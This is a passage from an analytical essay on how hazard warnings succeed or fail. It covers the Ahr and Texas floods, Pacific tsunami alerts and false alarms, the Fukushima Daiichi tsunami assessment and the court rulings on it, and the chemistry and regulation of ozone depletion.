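The warning chain failed between the forecasting centre and the people in the valley. German flood forecasts mostly gave a water level at a gauge, and local disaster managers needed the hazard maps to see which streets that level would flood. Vorogushyn and colleagues equate 5.46 metres at Altenahr with 609 cubic metres per second, so by eight in the evening the centre was forecasting a flood nearly twice as large as the worst one on the maps. Power and mobile networks also failed across the region that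 night. Vorogushyn and colleagues think better maps would have left people better prepared, but they say it is speculation whether the maps would have saved lives, because that depended on what local officials decided.

### The Guadalupe River, July 2025

In the Texas floods of July 2025, the alert came in good time for the places that flooded first. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives the timeline. At 1:18 p.m. on 3 July, the local Weather Service office issued a flood watch, which means flooding is possible, for eight counties including Kerr County. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July, it sent a flash flood warning to mobile phones. The Guadalupe reached flood stage at the village of Hunt at about 3 a.m. and peaked at 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) at 5:10 a.m. The flooding in central Texas killed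 at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County, including 37 children.

The lead time at Hunt was 106 minutes, against a national goal of 65. In Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, it was 26 minutes, because the first flash flood warning to cover the town went out at 5:34 a.m. The office had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville two hours earlier, but the system does not send that kind of warning to phones. NOAA objected, correctly, that the goal applies to averages, and said the office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The Inspector General's staff replied that an average hides the differences between communities, and this one does hide Kerrville's much shorter lead time.

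The wording of the phone messages may also have been a problem. The office marked all its flash flood warnings as threatening at least "considerable" damage, because the lowest grade does not reach phones, so the label could not distinguish an ordinary flash flood from a very dangerous one. The 1:14 and 3:35 messages were identical except for their expiry times. Both described the situation as life-threatening and told people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding. None of the four phone messages up to 5:34 told people to move to higher ground, although the longer versions published elsewhere did from 3:35 on.

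Local warning systems had several weaknesses. The South Fork of the river had no gauge upstream of Hunt, so forecasters could not see the flood building there. They began telephoning the county at about 3:38 a.m. With no one on the ground to ask, they relied on radar and rain gauges and declared a flash flood emergency at 4:03. They did not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the emergency management coordinator until 6:19. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the coordinator told legislators he had been asleep until about 5:30. The river authority had applied for grants for a flood warning system in the 2010s and later changed its plans, according to testimony in The Texas Tribune (2025).

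The Weather Service office also had 6 of its 27 posts vacant, including the one responsible for preparing local officials to use its warnings. Staff said the vacancies made no difference that night. This is believable for forecasting, since the office kept an extra meteorologist on until 2 a.m., after the first flash flood warning, and two lead meteorologists, the usual number for a shift, covered the rest of the night. Some county officials had no account on the service's chat system. Someone in the vacant preparedness post might have fixed this, but the post had been empty only since May.

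Twenty-five campers died at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls about 5 miles upstream of Hunt. In a 115-page report published in June 2026, investigators for the Texas Legislature found that camp officials had ample time to evacuate, according to the Miami Herald. The owner, Dick Eastland, and a night watchman were up after the flash flood warnings came. FOX 4's *New report details key failings by Camp Mystic during deadly 2025 floods* quotes the finding that at least 39 other adults could have helped, "but there was no plan for them to do so". The camp banned phones in the cabins and had not given counsellors walkie-talkies, and its leaders did not use the loudspeakers to order an evacuation, the Miami Herald reported. State lawmakers say that laws they passed in 2025 deal with every failing except the counsellors' inability to reach the owners during the flood, according to The Texas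 Tribune (2026).

By the cost-loss rule, the camp should have moved the girls uphill even if a dangerous flood was fairly unlikely, because they would have lost little more than a night's sleep in a false alarm. But someone must decide beforehand who will wake the cabins and where everyone will go.

A verification table would count both floods as hits because alerts came before the worst of the water, but it would not show whether anyone moved to safety. With a rehearsed plan, Camp Mystic could have evacuated when the alert came. On the Ahr, a longer record of past floods might have helped people grasp a forecast of 7 metres when the highest water they remembered was 3.7 metres.

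## Tsunamis: reliable alerts and a disregarded long-range warning

A tsunami is a series of long waves that starts when something, usually an earthquake, suddenly displaces a large volume of seawater. People on the far side of an ocean now get hours of notice and a fairly accurate forecast of the waves. Long-range warnings about where a large tsunami could strike have been taken less seriously, most famously at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan.

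### The Pacific alert system and its false alarms

On 1 April 1946 a tsunami from Alaska crossed the Pacific and killed 187 people, most of them in Hawaii, where nobody had any warning. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up an alert system the next year without new funding, and it began operating on 12 August 1948.

The system could predict arrival times because a tsunami's speed in the open ocean depends only on the depth of the water. The speed is √(*gd*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *d* is the depth, or about 700 kilometres an hour in 4,000 metres of water. Once seismologists had located an earthquake, they could use a chart to find when any tsunami would reach Hawaii. Alerts in 1952 and 1957 came before real tsunamis, and the system received more funding as a result. It also failed at times, as in 1975, when a human error left Hawaii without an alert for a local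 tsunami that killed two people.

The chart showed when a tsunami would arrive, but not whether one had formed or how large it was. Only a tiny percentage of undersea earthquakes cause a dangerous tsunami, according to *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System*, an AP report from the weeks after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004. The danger depends largely on how much water the seabed lifts, which early seismic readings don't reliably show. Sea-level readings could take hours to arrive, so forecasters often had to issue a warning based on the earthquake alone.

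AP gave an estimate that 75 per cent of the Pacific system's warnings were false alarms, about the same ratio as for American tornado warnings in 2003. But a false tsunami warning costs much more, because people have to leave the coast instead of sheltering briefly in a cellar. In 1986 officials evacuated Waikiki and sent all state employees home for a tsunami that did no harm. Cars jammed the roads inside the evacuation zones, where a large wave would have caught them. The state government put the cost at about $112 million, adjusted for inflation, and the episode damaged public trust in the warnings. Another unnecessary evacuation in 1994 cost an estimated $30 million.

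### From earthquake to flooding forecast

The Waikiki evacuation helped NOAA researchers get money for DART (Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis), a system that measures tsunamis in the deep ocean before they reach land. A pressure sensor on the seabed registers changes in the weight of the water above it, which lets it measure a passing tsunami to within about half a centimetre. Ordinary wind waves hardly affect the pressure at that depth. The sensor sends its readings by sound to a surface buoy, which relays them by satellite to the warning centres.

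Forecasters then have to turn a few centimetres of water in mid-ocean into a forecast for a particular harbour. NOAA (2025) describes software that does this by combining the readings with a library of scenarios computed in advance. The library holds more than 2,000 simulated tsunamis, each from a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on one stretch of a known earthquake zone. In deep water a tsunami is tiny compared with the depth, so waves from neighbouring stretches simply add together. The software therefore treats the wave at a sensor as a weighted sum,

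*h*(*t*) ≈ *a*₁*u*₁(*t*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*t*) + …,

where *h*(*t*) is the measured change in sea level at time *t*, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the changes that two of the scenarios would produce at that sensor, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their weights. It chooses the weights that bring the sum closest to the readings. The same weights then give the wave approaching any other coast. Waves in shallow water no longer add up so simply, so a separate model with a grid as fine as 50 metres works out how far the water will run inland. As the wave passes more sensors, the software updates the forecast.

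The sensors soon prevented an unnecessary evacuation. In November 2003 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck off the Aleutian Islands, and forecasters issued a warning. They withdrew it within an hour because the seabed readings showed a very small wave. The tsunami was an inch high when it reached Hawaii, and AP reported that avoiding an evacuation had saved an estimated $68 million. Only a handful of sensors were in place at the time. NOAA had 39 by 2008, and the international network now has more than 70. A few good cases don't show how far the false alarm ratio has fallen since, but the sensors clearly supply the information that forecasters lacked in 1986.

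On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami across the Pacific. The warning system gave Hawaii a flooding forecast six hours before the first wave arrived. Flooding reached all the islands, as forecast, and nobody there died.

The next earthquake of comparable size, magnitude 8.8, struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, gives the timeline in an opinion article. The earthquake struck at 1:25 p.m. Hawaiian time. At 2:43 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center put the whole state under a warning, with waves of 3 to 10 feet (0.9 to 3 metres) expected in exposed harbours facing north and northwest. The first wave arrived more than four hours later. Gauges measured waves from 3 feet at Hanalei to 5.7 feet at Kahului. Water covered some car parks and marinas on the northern sides of the islands,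 but no casualties or major damage were reported.

The measured waves fell within the forecast range, although that range was wide, at 3 to 10 feet. Businger says that once readings from buoys and gauges come in, forecasts of wave height are usually within 10 to 20 per cent of the actual height. He criticises how the state used the forecasts. Officials sounded sirens every hour across all of Oahu, including the south shore, where no tsunami was noticeable. Hospitals cancelled operations, and traffic jammed across the island, as it had in Waikiki in 1986. Many people spoke of "crying wolf". A reader replied under the article that tsunamis have wrapped round the islands before and struck the far side, which is a fair argument for evacuating more of the coast than the forecast identifies.

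The official threshold for a tsunami warning is a wave of at least 3 feet with flooding on land. In a verification table, the warning would therefore count as a hit on the northern shores and a false alarm on the southern ones. People who spent the evening stuck in traffic on the south shore probably would not make that distinction.

### Who gets an alert, and for how small a wave

The *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026), which the Washington State Tsunami Program prepared with the other states and territories most exposed to tsunamis, discusses a dispute over the same threshold. An official US "tsunami warning" triggers phone alerts and sirens. For waves of 1 to 3 feet, which mostly endanger swimmers and boats, the warning centres issue a "tsunami advisory", which does not trigger them. In 2021 the National Weather Service announced that it would drop the word "advisory" from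 all its messages because its research, which covered weather but not tsunamis, had found that many people misunderstood the word.

Without the advisory level, any coast expecting a wave of more than a foot would get a full warning. The Washington State Tsunami Program expects this would cause many needless evacuations, in which people could be hurt or killed, and that more people would then ignore the warnings that mattered. The Weather Service's alternative was to rename the advisory as a second kind of warning, but automatic sirens and phone systems might not distinguish between the two. The states and territories preferred this to losing the lower level, and then asked for a full study before any change. The number of false alarms can therefore depend on the labels officials choose as well as on forecasters' skill.

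The analysis also lists gaps in who receives alerts. Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands still need a way to send alerts to mobile phones, and officials need to be able to switch on sirens remotely. The participating states and territories want better forecasts for inner coasts and better translation of messages. They also want the warning centres to clarify or drop the phrase "danger still being evaluated", which does little to help people on a beach decide what to do.

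### The Indian Ocean in 2004 and Tonga in 2022

The Indian Ocean had no alert system on 26 December 2004, when an earthquake off Sumatra caused the deadliest tsunami on record. The tsunami killed more than 227,000 people in about fifteen countries.

In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's meteorological department, warned that a tsunami could strike the country's southwestern coast. Officials dismissed the warning, partly because they feared it would frighten tourists away. People there had no memory of a great tsunami that would have supported him. After the 2004 tsunami, geologists dug into the coasts of Thailand and Sumatra and found sheets of sand left by earlier tsunamis. The last one of similar size in Thailand had struck roughly 600 years before.

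The Indian Ocean tsunami was therefore an instance of a recurrent hazard, but people on the Thai coast could easily have thought it unprecedented. Dharmasaroja was right, but his warning, like Einstein's letter, is a single remembered success. The evidence of earlier tsunamis in Thailand was under the ground, unlike the evidence on the Ahr, which was painted on a house, so a lack of past cases in human records may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

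An alert system could have given Thailand and Sri Lanka time to evacuate, but it would have done little for the coasts nearest the earthquake. The National Research Council's *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (2011) reports that the first waves reached the Indonesian island of Simeulue as little as eight minutes after the shaking stopped, yet only seven of its roughly 78,000 people died, though most lived on the coast. Families there told stories of a 1907 tsunami said to have killed thousands, which ended with an instruction to run to the hills if the ground shook and the sea drew back. People on the mainland of Aceh had between 20 and 45 minutes, but few knew what the earthquake meant. Many gathered outdoors for fear of aftershocks and missed their chance to escape.

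Simeulue's islanders relied on knowledge of a single tsunami almost a century earlier. Tilly Smith, a ten-year-old English girl on a beach in Phuket, relied instead on what she had learned about tsunamis at school two weeks before. She recognised the retreating sea as a warning sign and convinced her parents, who alerted the hotel staff and other tourists. The National Research Council credits her with saving more than 100 people. She knew how tsunamis work because scientists had studied many earlier ones in other places.

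The Pacific system also had trouble with an unusual event. In January 2022 a volcano in Tonga erupted and sent a tsunami across the ocean. The warning centres' procedures started from the location and size of an earthquake, so the centres struggled to judge the threat and issued late and confusing information. An experimental NOAA forecast that used seabed sensors did better, because the sensors register a wave whatever caused it. NOAA is now working to bring such forecasts into regular use.

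### The long-range warning about Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast and started its six reactors in the 1970s. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, more than twice the height of the wave the original designers had assumed. These figures and most of the agreed facts about the warning appear in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022).

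In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating the tsunami that a nuclear plant should withstand. Engineers began with the past tsunami that had affected the site most. They worked out what sort of earthquake would explain its wave heights along the coast, varied the details of that earthquake within reasonable limits, and took the worst result. The method allowed for a tsunami somewhat worse than the one on record, but it still used that tsunami as its starting point.

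That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment that used a wider reference class. In 1896 an earthquake off Sanriku, well to the north of the plant, had caused a devastating tsunami. The experts judged that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench between Sanriku and the Boso peninsula near Tokyo, including off Fukushima.

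They had few cases to count. According to CNIC's *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, from the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, the assessment listed three such earthquakes along the whole stretch in 400 years. If they occur at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−3*t*/400),

which gives 20 per cent over 30 years and 31 per cent over 50. The published figures were about 20 and 30 per cent. For the part of the trench off Fukushima alone, the assessment gave 6 per cent over 30 years, or roughly once in 500 years. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the doubt concerns the decision to treat the whole trench as one group. A seismologist who thought the trench off Fukushima behaved differently from the trench off Sanriku would have reached a much lower figure.

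Older evidence came from the Jogan tsunami of 869, which swept over the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and left sand far inland. Geologists had been publishing studies of these deposits since around 1990. The deposits were evidence that very large tsunamis had struck this part of the coast, but they were not enough on their own to determine how high the water would rise at a site farther south.

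In 2006 the national Nuclear Safety Commission issued new guidance requiring plants to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected in their working lives, even an extremely rare one. The regulator told the operators to check whether their plants did. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to apply the engineers' method to the earthquake in the 2002 assessment. In about April 2008 the company reported that the water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the southeastern edge of the site and flood the ground around Unit 4 to a depth of about 2.6 metres.

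TEPCO considered what it could do against such a wave but decided not to act immediately. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, chose to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment further. The executives have said in their defence that the assessment was too uncertain to act on. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, argues that managers looked for other expert opinions to justify putting off the expense. CNIC's *News Watch* says they delayed and rejected measures that employees had requested and an executive committee had approved. Hamabe is a law professor who wants directors to face stricter liability, and CNIC opposes nuclear power, so neither is neutral. But nobody disputes that the plant had no new protection against such a wave when the tsunami came.

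### What came in 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 released more than 20 times as much energy as the one in the assessment. It cut the supply from the grid, and seawater then covered almost the whole site of Units 1 to 4 and flooded the emergency power equipment. Three reactors had been running before the earthquake. Without power to cool them, they overheated and their fuel was badly damaged. Hydrogen explosions then wrecked several of the buildings.

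| | 2002 assessment and 2008 calculation | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude (a scale based on the waves) | about 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Area of fault that slipped | 200 × 50 km | about 450 × 200 km |
| Highest water at the site, above sea level | 15.7 m, at the southeastern edge | about 15.5 m, near the main buildings |
| Greatest depth near the main buildings | about 2.6 m | about 5.5 m |
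| Where seawater came onto the site | southeast | east and southeast |

The similarity between the actual 15.5 metres (the depth of the water plus the height of the ground) and the calculated 15.7 makes TEPCO's prediction look more accurate than it was. The calculated wave would have reached 15.7 metres only at one edge of the site. Along the eastern front, which faces the sea, it would have stayed below 10 metres and not come over the top. The actual tsunami came over both sides and was about twice as deep around the buildings. The warning was right that a tsunami could flood the reactor site, but it greatly underestimated the amount of water.

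### Was the wave foreseeable?

Japanese courts have disagreed about this for years. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges found "a considerable scientific reliability" in the 2002 assessment because Japan's leading earthquake and tsunami researchers had compiled it. They found the 2008 calculation similarly credible. They also held that a nuclear operator has a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote.

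In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order. As Nuclear Engineering International reports, the presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a strong enough basis for rapid construction work. He called the tsunami that destroyed the plant "not foreseeable". According to Hamabe, the court noted that seismologists disagreed and that the government's own Central Disaster Prevention Council had left the assessment out of its plans. Hiroyuki Kawai, the shareholders' lawyer, called the verdict "extremely unjust and logically contradictory", and the shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

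The criminal courts had reached a similar view to the High Court's. Public prosecutors dropped the case against three executives, but a citizens' panel had them charged with negligence over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during and after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 because it doubted that the assessment was "objectively reliable", as quoted by CNIC. The Supreme Court made the acquittal of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, final in March 2025. According to Newsday, the court reasoned that nobody could have predicted a tsunami of that size from the 2002 assessment. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

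The owner of a plant 10 metres above the sea mainly needed to know whether a wave could rise higher than that, and the 2008 calculation had indicated that one could, although nobody could have derived the tsunami from a magnitude 9.1 earthquake from the assessment. It is harder to say how far the executives should have trusted the calculation. A criminal court asks whether the evidence was so clear that ignoring it was a crime, but an engineer designing a nuclear plant has to guard against much less likely events, and a chance of one in 500 each year is not especially small by that standard. By the cost-loss rule, a 6 per cent chance of losing 13.3 trillion yen would justify spending up to about 800 billion yen on protection, provided that the wave would have caused the accident and the protection would have prevented it.

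Both provisos mattered when evacuees sued the government for failing to make TEPCO act. High courts had ruled against the government in three of the four cases that reached the Supreme Court, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The Sendai High Court, for example, held that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and should have intervened by the end of 2006. In June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed these rulings, three to one.

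The majority accepted that the 2008 calculation was reasonable. But it said that Japanese plants at the time used seawalls to keep tsunamis out, so TEPCO would probably have built one to stop the calculated wave. It reasoned that this wall would have mainly protected the southeastern side, and that the real tsunami would probably have flooded the buildings anyway. CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* criticizes the court for avoiding a clear decision on whether the tsunami was foreseeable. That is a fair description, though the court's reasoning didn't require such a decision.

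The argument is persuasive if a wall was the only realistic response. AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025) reports that the shareholders in the other case said TEPCO had other options, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground. Power equipment high enough above the site would have stayed dry whichever side the water came from. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno replied to such arguments in a concurring opinion, saying that no expert seems to have seriously called for further protection on top of a seawall before the accident, and that judges should not demand it with hindsight. He still thought that both TEPCO and the government had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment and consider protection.

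Justice Koichi Kusano concluded that the calculated wave might well not have caused a meltdown. He reasoned that it would probably have knocked out emergency power everywhere except Unit 6, but that the smaller earthquake would have left the grid supply intact, and Units 1 and 2 could probably have gone on using it. His reasoning about the other two damaged units relied partly on chance circumstances that no one deciding in 2008 could have counted on. Unit 4 was shut down for inspection, with no fuel in its reactor, and Unit 3 was drawing its outside power through Unit 2 because its own equipment was under construction.

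Later rulings have followed the 2022 decision. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine more group lawsuits, which left TEPCO liable and the government not. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ruled the same way in a case brought by 221 evacuees. The court reasoned that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, according to 张 (2026) in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a Xinhua report. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of the evacuees about 90 million yen in total, out of the 2.9 billion they had claimed from the company and the government. TEPCO's liability does not in itself mean that it should have foreseen the tsunami, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for damage whether or not it was at fault.

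The 2008 decision to ask for more research would have been easier to defend if the research had been likely to produce an answer soon. When forecasters doubt an alert about a distant tsunami, a reading from the next seabed sensor may settle the question within the hour. More work on old deposits might have reduced the uncertainty about the trench off Fukushima, but a two-year study could not have resolved it, because the earthquakes in question come once in several centuries. TEPCO could have moved some of its emergency power supply uphill while the engineers were still deliberating.

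## Ozone depletion: a warning from chemistry before any measured loss

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. They had no past cases to draw on, whereas the seismologists who assessed the Japan Trench had three past earthquakes to count. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, above the weather (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Stratospheric Ozone*).

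The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them because they replaced flammable or toxic refrigerants. They also made good propellants, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

### The argument step by step

Molina and Rowland asked where CFCs go after they escape. Judging from air samples, the atmosphere held roughly as much of the two main kinds as industry had ever made, so hardly anything was removing them. Rain and the oceans take up very little because CFCs barely dissolve in water. CFCs do not react with hydroxyl (OH), which breaks down many other gases. Sunlight near the ground passes through CFCs without breaking them down.

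CFCs therefore last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, which splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The cycle usually stops when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but hydroxyl can later release the chlorine.

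The long lifetime of CFCs made the problem much larger. If emissions stay constant, the amount of a gas in the air levels off at yearly emissions multiplied by the gas's average lifetime. In 1974 the air held about five years' production at the current rate. Molina and Rowland calculated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years, so the amount would eventually reach about 8 to 30 times the 1974 level even if production stopped growing. (They gave a range of 10 to 30.)

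The gas's long lifetime also made waiting risky. If emissions stopped, the fraction left after *t* years would be e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the lifetime. With a lifetime of 100 years, 61 per cent would remain after 50. Some of the gas already released would also still be rising towards the stratosphere, so Molina and Rowland expected any observed ozone loss to worsen before it improved.

Rowland and Molina judged how much ozone was at stake from an earlier estimate for high-flying aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone in a cycle similar to chlorine's. The estimate was that a certain rate of nitrogen oxide emission would reduce total ozone by about 6 per cent. CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release chlorine atoms at about the same rate, and chlorine monoxide reacts with free oxygen six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen compound. Reason's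 *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical magazine article, gives Rowland and Molina's prediction as a loss of 7 to 13 per cent over a century.

The argument rested on a chemical mechanism, and chemists had already tested several of its steps in the laboratory. Molina and Rowland had measured how strongly CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, and others had measured the speeds of the main reactions. But the behaviour of the stratosphere itself was mostly inferred, and nobody had yet detected the chlorine that CFCs were supposed to release there. The estimate of the strength of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the speed at which air mixes upwards and the amount of hydroxyl were also uncertain. The calculation covered only reactions between gases, and Molina and Rowland pointed out that chemists knew almost nothing about how chlorine might react on the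 surfaces of particles.

Past ozone records could not have shown whether CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. There was no earlier episode to examine, because almost no CFCs occur naturally and industry had released most of them too recently for many to have reached the stratosphere. Ozone also varies considerably with season and latitude, as the station records in Rowland (2006) illustrate, so a loss of 1 per cent would have been very hard to detect.

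### Four estimates in eight years

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory repeatedly and estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if people went on using CFCs. The first two figures below come from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), and the later two come from a timeline by the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT).

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone | Main reason for the figure or the change |
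|---|---|---|
| September 1976 | 7.5% | Chemists had realised that another compound, chlorine nitrate, holds some chlorine in a harmless form |
| November 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl proved much faster than expected, and hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
| March 1982 | 5–9% | New measurements implied less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere |
| February 1984 | 2–4% | Chemists revised the reaction rates again |

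The 1984 estimate was at most a quarter of the 1979 one. According to Reason, the academy thought by 1984 that total ozone might increase, presumably because other gases in the air were changing too. According to Jacobs's summary, a British government report had already called such estimates "of doubtful significance".

The predictions kept changing because chemists were measuring individual steps more accurately, and the revisions left the basic cycle intact. A sceptic could still reasonably have said that a theory with such unstable predictions was a poor basis for regulation, but even the lowest estimate implied serious harm. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cites a 1982 academy estimate of 12,000 to 30,000 additional skin cancers for every 1 per cent of ozone lost, so a 2 per cent loss would mean at least 24,000.

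### Objections and early restrictions

CFC manufacturers objected, correctly, that nobody had observed any loss of ozone and that the case rested on computer models with uncertain inputs. DuPont, the largest of them, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. Waiting for an observed loss was a problem because the gases would remain in the air for decades afterwards.

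Critics also argued that nature puts far more chlorine into the air than industry does. *A Hole in the Sky* lists sea spray and volcanic gases as natural sources. However, sea salt and hydrogen chloride dissolve easily in water, so rain washes most of them out before they reach the stratosphere, while CFCs get there because they do not dissolve.

In September 1976 the academy advised the government to postpone regulation, although it accepted the theory, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A delay of a year or two was defensible because one year's emissions are small compared with the decades of emissions that would produce the full loss, but that reasoning would not have justified waiting until the damage was visible.

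As early as October 1976, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed phasing out CFCs in aerosols. The Consumer Product Safety Commission granted a petition in November for similar rules on household sprays, as Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, reported at the time. The United States banned CFC aerosols in October 1978. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious about restricting them.

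The aerosol ban was an easy decision under the cost-loss rule because companies could cheaply replace most CFC sprays with pumps or other propellants. Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder to change, and the ban did not cover them. In April 1980 the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, but the plan lapsed under the next administration.

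International talks moved more slowly. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held the first international meeting on the problem in March 1977. A UNEP paper for the later negotiations estimated that the two main CFCs would eventually cause an ozone loss of 3 to 10 per cent, and that related chemicals would add about a third to that. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and exchange information, but they could not agree on limits for CFCs.

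### The hole over Antarctica

In October 1984, eight months after the academy's lowest estimate, a British team led by Joe Farman detected a 40 per cent loss of ozone over Antarctica in the southern spring, using ground measurements at Halley Bay. The team's paper appeared in Nature in May 1985. In August 1985, NASA's satellite data confirmed that the loss extended over a vast area. The satellite had recorded the low values earlier, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors. The hole that now forms each spring is a region of very thin ozone. The largest on record, in 2000, covered about 30 million square kilometres, an area larger than North America.

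None of the academy's estimates had indicated anything like the 40 per cent loss, although a loss in one region and season is not directly comparable with a 2 to 4 per cent loss averaged over the world. The models did not predict the larger loss because they included only reactions between gases, the limitation Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974.

In most of the stratosphere, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hold the bulk of the chlorine and do no harm to ozone. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two compounds react with each other:

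HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes from the particles, and when the sun returns in spring, light splits it into chlorine atoms. These attack ozone by the first of the 1974 reactions. The second can't go fast enough to explain the hole, because free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height and season. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules join together, and sunlight breaks the pair apart:

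ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

This frees both chlorine atoms without any need for free oxygen, so the destruction can continue quickly through the spring.

Chemists suggested within about a year of Farman's paper that the clouds played a role, but other explanations were still possible. Some scientists thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected nitrogen compounds formed by solar activity. In August and September 1987, NASA sent a high-altitude research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. Its instruments measured roughly a hundred times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide inside the hole, and ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. They detected neither the rising air nor the extra nitrogen oxides that the rival theories required.

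Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would carry chlorine into the stratosphere, that the chlorine would destroy ozone in a repeating cycle, and that this was dangerous. They were wrong about the place, the speed and part of the chemistry. They expected chlorine to form mainly at 25 to 35 kilometres and to thin the ozone layer gradually, but the worst losses came lower down, over Antarctica, within about a decade. The cycle they described does operate, mainly in the upper stratosphere, but it did not produce the ozone hole.

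The academy's reviews had described the known reactions more accurately but had not discovered the missing ones. A government that followed the published figures would have worried less and less between 1979 and 1984, while the Antarctic ozone loss grew. The missing reactions made the calculated risk too low, but a different omission could have made it too high, so this case does not justify raising every theory's estimate of risk.

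### The treaty: theory or observation?

On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by about the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out and added other chemicals. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

Governments took the early steps in response to the theory. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that led to regulation, attributes both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol to the discovery of the hole. The dates do not support this for the convention, which governments signed two months before Farman's paper appeared. The American aerosol ban came almost seven years before the paper.

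The credit for the protocol is harder to divide between the theory and the hole. The theory alone had not persuaded governments to accept limits in March 1985, and thirty months later they agreed to halve CFC use. The hole was the most striking development in between and surely added urgency, but DuPont also came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The negotiators signed before NASA announced the first findings of the 1987 flights, so they did not yet have strong evidence that CFCs had caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the treaty was based on the theory of worldwide depletion rather than on events in Antarctica. He had an interest in presenting the treaty as far-sighted, but the timing is consistent with his account.

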